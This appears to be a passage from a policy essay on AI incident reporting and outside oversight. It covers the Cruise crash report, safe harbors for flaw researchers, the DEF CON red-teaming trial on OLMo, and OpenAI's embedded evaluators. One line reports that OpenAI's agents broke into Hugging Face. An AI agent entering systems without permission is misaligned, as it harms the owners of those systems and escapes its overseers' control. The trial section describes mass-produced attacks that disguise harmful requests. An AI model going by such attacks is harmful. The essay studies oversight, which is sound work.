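In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. For the most serious crashes, companies had one day to send a first report and ten days to update it. NHTSA extended the first limit to five days in 2025. The time limit starts when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a customer's complaint or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the allegation. This avoids a weakness of the AI reporting laws, which may not require a company to report a complaint it never investigates.

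A revealing test came on October 2, 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's early public account and its first report to NHTSA described the first collision and the taxi's braking but left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before a meeting with California's motor vehicle department the day after the crash. In meetings with officials, Cruise tried to show the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted it and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

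California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That November, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December.

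The case shows that mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee an honest report. But the requirement to describe the crash made the omission an offense, and officials could compare the report with a video. Without the order, Cruise might have faced little more than criticism for an incomplete press statement. There is less evidence that the order makes roads safer. NHTSA has used the reports to choose what to investigate, but they omit the miles driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate.

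The early clock would suit AI, but the trigger needs more thought. An airbag either inflates or doesn't, but a conversation often has no clear point of failure. If every complaint about a distressing answer counted as notice, regulators would receive far too many reports. The rule could start with allegations of a death, a hospital stay, a credible threat to a named person, or an agent that destroyed data or entered a system without permission. This would still miss slow psychological harm, and a system like Yellow Card is better suited to detecting that.

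### Protecting people who test models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and many colleagues, argues that companies can't find all the important flaws in their own models. It proposes standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, company programs that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and promise legal protection, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it concerns. Longpre later led the work on FLARE-AI.

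Legal protection of this kind is called a safe harbor. The company promises not to sue people who test in good faith, which means avoiding harm to others, limiting the private data they see and reporting what they find. In an earlier paper, Longpre and colleagues also asked companies not to close these people's accounts, since researchers who lose access can't continue their work. Attackers could claim to be researchers, which is one objection to safe harbors, but the protection depends on what people did, so someone who stole data or harmed users would not qualify.

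Another objection is that such programs will attract many weak reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence from a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged whether each report was important, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the model's documentation.

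The panel sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a known weakness without showing that the model failed systematically. When the panel offered $50 for interesting single prompts, participants began mass-producing attacks that disguised a harmful request. The panel then stopped paying for single attacks of that kind and reserved $500 awards for evidence of a broader failure.

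The objection about floods of reports is therefore justified, but the trial also shows that people can learn to report better. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who first submitted isolated prompts and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several discussions, he demonstrated systematic failures and received $2,350. Because some participants' arguments did not match their own data, they recommend templates, published examples of good reports and a reputation system. But a reputation system would be unfair to ordinary users, because most people who see a chatbot encourage a delusion have never reported anything before.

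The trial's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures. If a model fails 2 percent of the time, someone who tries 500 prompts will get about ten bad answers, which look much more alarming alone than beside the other 490. Companies can mislead in the same way by showing only the good answers.

The panel also learned that its own product's safety filter had a more permissive setting than expected, which made attacks easier. Participants couldn't see that setting, and users of commercial chatbots usually can't either. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, although its documentation seemed to support that use. The institute changed the documentation to rule out legal advice, which warned responsible users but did not stop the model from giving it.

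### Deadlines, change logs and snapshots

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has recommended since 2020 that federal agencies acknowledge a security report within three business days, assess it within seven days and resolve it within 90. AI companies could adopt similar limits, but a deadline for a first reply would achieve little by itself. OpenAI answered Jane Doe within a day, and an automatic email could meet any such deadline. A deadline would be useful if it required someone with access to the logs to assess the report.

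Cost is a fair objection. Handling the 15,000 weekly complaints in the earlier example would take about 65 readers. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $10 million a year, which the largest AI companies can afford but a startup can't. Limits could depend on a company's number of users, and companies could give reports of danger the fastest human review.

Public change logs would let users compare the date of a problem with the date of a change. Companies object that logs can help attackers and reveal commercial plans. Project Zero's practice suggests a compromise in which companies promptly publish the date, the product and the kind of behavior affected, but withhold the details until the change has reached everyone. They could publish small tests in a monthly list.

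Snapshots would let investigators repeat a user's conversation on the version that produced it. Keeping every version running would be expensive, but companies could store old versions and start them only for an investigation. They would have to save more than the model, because all six faults in Anthropic's two postmortems were in the servers or the product layer, and a saved copy of Claude's weights would have revealed none of them. Hidden instructions, default settings and the version of the surrounding software take little space to store. A faulty server is harder to preserve, so investigators would need the original logs.

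### Outside investigators and the OpenAI dismissals

Companies could let someone independent read those logs. METR read such logs in the summer of 2026 when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

About three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

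OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR.

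Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him, in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They write that rules for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time" and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department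 to remove her access, that it failed to do so, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts. The letter confirms that Balesni shared material and that Wang opened a sensitive email, so OpenAI may have had real concerns about information security. But OpenAI's reference to "clear policies" is hard to reconcile with rules that were still developing, unless it means different policies. Wang's case also doesn't seem to involve an outside evaluator. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for talking to evaluators.

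They are better evidence that employees did not know where the limits were. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. A careful employee who reads that Korbak lost his job over his contact with METR may well decide to say less, whether or not Korbak's account is right. California's SB 53 protects some employees who take safety concerns to the authorities or their superiors, but the law doesn't clearly cover a conversation with METR. In aviation, NASA would have received such information under rules everyone knew in advance.

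The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow evaluators' access. The first fear did not come true. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organizations that would work inside the company.

The access is narrower than Altman promised, though nothing public shows that the dismissals are the reason. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not "employee-like". For six weeks, Transluce's staff can read many transcripts from training and testing, as well as models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety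 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

Conversations with staff are restricted too. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

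Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This guards against publishing rumors, but it gives OpenAI some control over inconvenient testimony. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

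OpenAI has good reasons for some of these limits. Its systems contain private data and valuable secrets, and details of a weakness could help attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, before the pilot, the company had asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Software researchers accept the same condition, but they can publish without the company's approval once the deadline passes.

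The four published plans cover training, tests, models' internal workings and OpenAI's own use of its models, but none includes a review of users' complaints. Investigating a complaint could begin with much less access. Allan Brooks let Steven Adler read his entire conversation with ChatGPT, and a user could similarly let an investigator see the company's records of one account. Privacy would then be a weak objection, except where the records concern someone else, as they did in Doe's case. In such cases, the investigator could read the records on the company's premises and publish only conclusions.

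### What a credible account contains

- **The worst part of what happened.** Cruise described the collision and left out the dragging, which made everything else it said harder to trust.
- **The date of the first report, and of each step after it.** NHTSA's clock starts with an unverified allegation, so a company can't shorten the delay by counting from the day it finished investigating.
- **The effect on the person, in that person's own terms.** Patients' reports to Yellow Card included details and possible reactions that professionals' reports had missed.
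- **The exact configuration.** The panel at DEF CON discovered that its own safety filter had an unexpected setting, which the name of the model would not have revealed.
- **How often it happened, and in how many tries.** With a complete log, readers can tell ten failures in 500 attempts from ten failures in ten.
- **What is fixed, what isn't, and when the remaining details will appear.** Project Zero publishes its deadlines before the technical details, so anyone can see when a company has missed one.
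- **Who checked the account, and what they could not see or publish.** Quinn Emanuel's findings looked different after Cruise's later admission. Transluce and Apollo have kept the right to describe the limits on their work.
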